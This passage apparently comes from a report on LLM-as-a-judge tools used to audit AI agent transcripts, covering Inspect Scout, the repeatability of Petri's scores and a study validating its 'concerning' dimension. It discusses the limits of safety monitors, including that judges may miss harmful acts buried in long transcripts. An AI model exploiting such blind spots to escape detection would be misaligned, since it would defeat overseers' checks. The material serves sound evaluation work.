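Inspect Scout comes closest to the grid if a team runs a separate scan for each check and sets a short segment length. The segment length matters because asking only one question doesn't shorten the text. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests judges that get one requirement and an agent's entire output, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. It identifies finding the relevant evidence as one of the main difficulties.

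Petri's scores aren't perfectly repeatable, even with fixed dimensions. When Anthropic had the same judge score each transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. Anthropic considers some variation useful in exploratory work because it makes the judge less likely to overlook the same transcripts every time. Meridian Labs recommends comparing models under an unchanged rubric instead of relying on absolute scores, and rerunning every side of the comparison if the rubric changes.

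*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), an outside study, supports that use for at least some dimensions. Petri's "concerning" dimension passed all three of the study's tests. Its AUROC was above 0.99 with the judges and auditors classed as reliable in the study, most of the variation in scores came from the models under test, and the results stabilised by ten repeats. Some other dimensions failed, for example because they measured something unrelated to safety. These tests show that the judge can distinguish between models, but not whether it detects every harmful act in a long transcript.
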